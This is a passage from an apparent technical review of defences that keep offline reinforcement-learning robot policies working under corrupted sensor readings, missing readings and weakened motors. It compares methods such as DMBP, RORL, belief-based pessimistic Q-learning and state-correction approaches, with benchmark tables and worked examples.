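| CQL | 28.0 → 55.1 | 49.7 → 83.4 | 70.9 → 90.2 | 49.5 → 76.2 |
| TD3+BC | 23.3 → 61.0 | 25.6 → 75.0 | 49.9 → 86.0 | 32.9 → 74.0 |
| Diffusion QL | 20.3 → 55.3 | 42.0 → 62.7 | 60.6 → 87.5 | 41.0 → 68.5 |
| BCQ | 13.3 → 46.6 | 25.6 → 51.2 | 47.3 → 69.2 | 28.7 → 55.7 |

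TD3+BC with readings repaired by DMBP beats RORL without them by 14 points, so repair helped more than smoothing in these tests. RORL with DMBP, which combines the two, has the best overall average. But when both policies use DMBP, RORL's lead over TD3+BC shrinks from 27 points to 5, and part of that remaining lead comes from RORL walking better on some datasets.

Repair lowered RORL's score in four of the 18 tests. The largest drop was on hopper-expert under min-Q, from 79.8 to 59.4. Repair also recovered much less of the lost score on expert data. On halfcheetah-expert, Gaussian noise of 0.1 reduced RORL's score to 3.7, and DMBP raised it only to 32.8, compared with 108.5 with accurate readings.

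The deliberate attacks were also the weak ones described earlier, although they accounted for the defence by denoising the 20 random readings before choosing among them. The min-Q attack was the older, less effective form, which evaluates the action at the false state. The later SHIFT attack got past DMBP in Atari games.

DMBP can also fill in missing readings. Yang and Xu blanked out one to five of the walker's 17 readings, and on medium-replay data the policies using DMBP lost little performance. Smoothing does not protect against missing readings, because a state with blanked readings can lie far outside any box in which the policy was smoothed.

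DMBP adds computation mainly at deployment, where RORL adds none. Before every action, DMBP runs several rounds of denoising on 50 copies, and the walker has only 0.008 seconds per action. Training the denoiser takes 300,000 gradient steps. It also requires clean data, as *ADG* (2025) points out, because the network learns from the recordings what a true state looks like.

### When the history is wrong from the start

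In their tests with missing readings, Yang and Xu hid nothing at the first step, so DMBP always began from a complete state. Ada and colleagues found that DMBP underperforms without the true initial state. The user also has to set the number of denoising rounds by hand, which amounts to guessing the size of the error in advance.

The start matters because their constant offsets affect the history as much as the new reading. If every position reading in a maze is two metres too far north, the new reading agrees perfectly with the history. Only the differences between successive readings are correct, because the offset cancels. Ada and colleagues therefore give their own diffusion model only these differences and the actions. Suppose the agent moves north for three steps and then hits a wall. It must have started three steps south of some wall, which in their example leaves four possible regions.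 They then choose among these regions using a forecast of the offset, based on offsets measured in earlier episodes. This is the correction that helped RORL so much in the maze tests described earlier.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) makes the same reasoning explicit for online agents. The agent keeps a *belief*, the set of states it could be in. After each action, it replaces this set with every state reachable from it, then discards those further than ε from the new reading.

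For example, suppose a cart moves exactly 1 metre per step and its position reading can be off by up to 0.3 metres. A first reading of 5.0 puts the cart between 4.7 and 5.3, so after one step it is between 5.7 and 6.3. If the next reading is 6.4, the cart is between 6.1 and 6.7. Both ranges must contain the true position, so the cart is between 6.1 and 6.3. The range of possible positions has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.2 metres, and 6.4 is ruled out as the true position.

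The agent then chooses the action whose lowest value over the remaining states M is highest:

$$\arg\max_a\;\min_{s\in M}Q(s,a)$$

Near a ledge, this means the agent steps forward only if every state in M is safe. A smooth policy has no such rule, because it responds to 6.4 much as it would to 6.2, regardless of what happened before.

When a robot has many continuous sensor readings, the exact set of possible states is too hard to compute, so Sun and Zheng use a recurrent network to generate a sample of them. They train the network on trajectories with artificial errors added, and an offline dataset could also supply those trajectories. Adapting the rest of their method to offline learning would take more work, because their agent learns online and chooses from a short list of actions.

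Using past observations doesn't always help, as the three-state world showed. An attacker could also try to shift the estimate slowly, keeping each false reading consistent with the last. Sun and Zheng leave the design of such an attacker as an open problem.

### Returning from unfamiliar states

Repairing observations can hide real disturbances. A denoiser trained on recorded walks may treat a real shove as sensor error and output an upright torso. State-correction methods are designed to handle such disturbances.

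State deviation correction (SDC) is an early defence. According to *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it learns a model of the dynamics and a model of how recorded states follow each other, then uses them to guide the agent from perturbed states back to familiar ones. It moves a recorded state *s* to a neighbour ŝ and trains the policy to choose an action at ŝ whose predicted next state is close to the data. A later method, out-of-sample state recovery (OSR), trains the policy at ŝ to agree with an *inverse dynamics model*, which estimates the action that leads from one given state to another. OSR does not use a predicted next state.

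Mao and colleagues object that a state often has several reasonable successors, some much better than others, and that plain correction can lead to a poor one, so their method aims for states that are valuable as well as familiar. The drawback of these methods is that they need extra models, whose errors grow in just the regions where the policy relies on them.

All three methods train on perturbed states, but they treat ŝ as the robot's true state. That training is no evidence of how the policies would perform under an observation attack. If anything, they would probably do badly, for the same reason as in the leaning-torso example at the start. A robot that could either be in a perturbed state or only observe one would need to work out which was happening before choosing a defence, and that again requires history.

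### Accurate readings, disturbed actions

A robot can also read its state perfectly and still apply the wrong torques, for example because a motor has weakened. Offline policies cope badly with this. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) trained TD3+BC policies on expert data and then scaled each torque up or down by as much as 30%, or 50% for Ant, a four-legged robot. They used a search algorithm to look for the most harmful combination of scalings, which stayed fixed for a whole episode. They then trained the policies online for another million steps with such disturbances.

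| Robot | Offline, undisturbed | Offline, disturbed | Fine-tuned, undisturbed | Fine-tuned, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 | 13.7 | 84.3 | 83.5 |
| Halfcheetah | 96.6 | 12.1 | 89.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | 119.9 | −21.0 | 130.0 | 91.6 |

Fine-tuning helped greatly, although hopper's score fell by 27 points without disturbances. A schedule that adjusted how often the disturbances occurred avoided most of that loss. After the same million steps, hopper scored 100.2 without disturbances and 87.9 with them.

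*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) found that offline policies were more vulnerable to disturbed actions than online ones, and that training on datasets with disturbed actions brought no significant improvement. Ayabe and colleagues attribute these results to pessimism. A robot with a weak motor has to command more torque than the recorded behaviour ever used, but offline methods train the policy to avoid such untried actions.

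The experiments tested ordinary TD3+BC, so they don't show directly how RORL would perform. But there is little reason to expect smoothing to help. A weak motor leaves the sensor readings accurate, so the fault affects the policy's input only by making the robot's state drift from its usual course. A smooth policy responds to small drifts with small changes in torque. DMBP might do worse still, because it predicts the next state from the policy's chosen action, while the weakened motor applies a different one.
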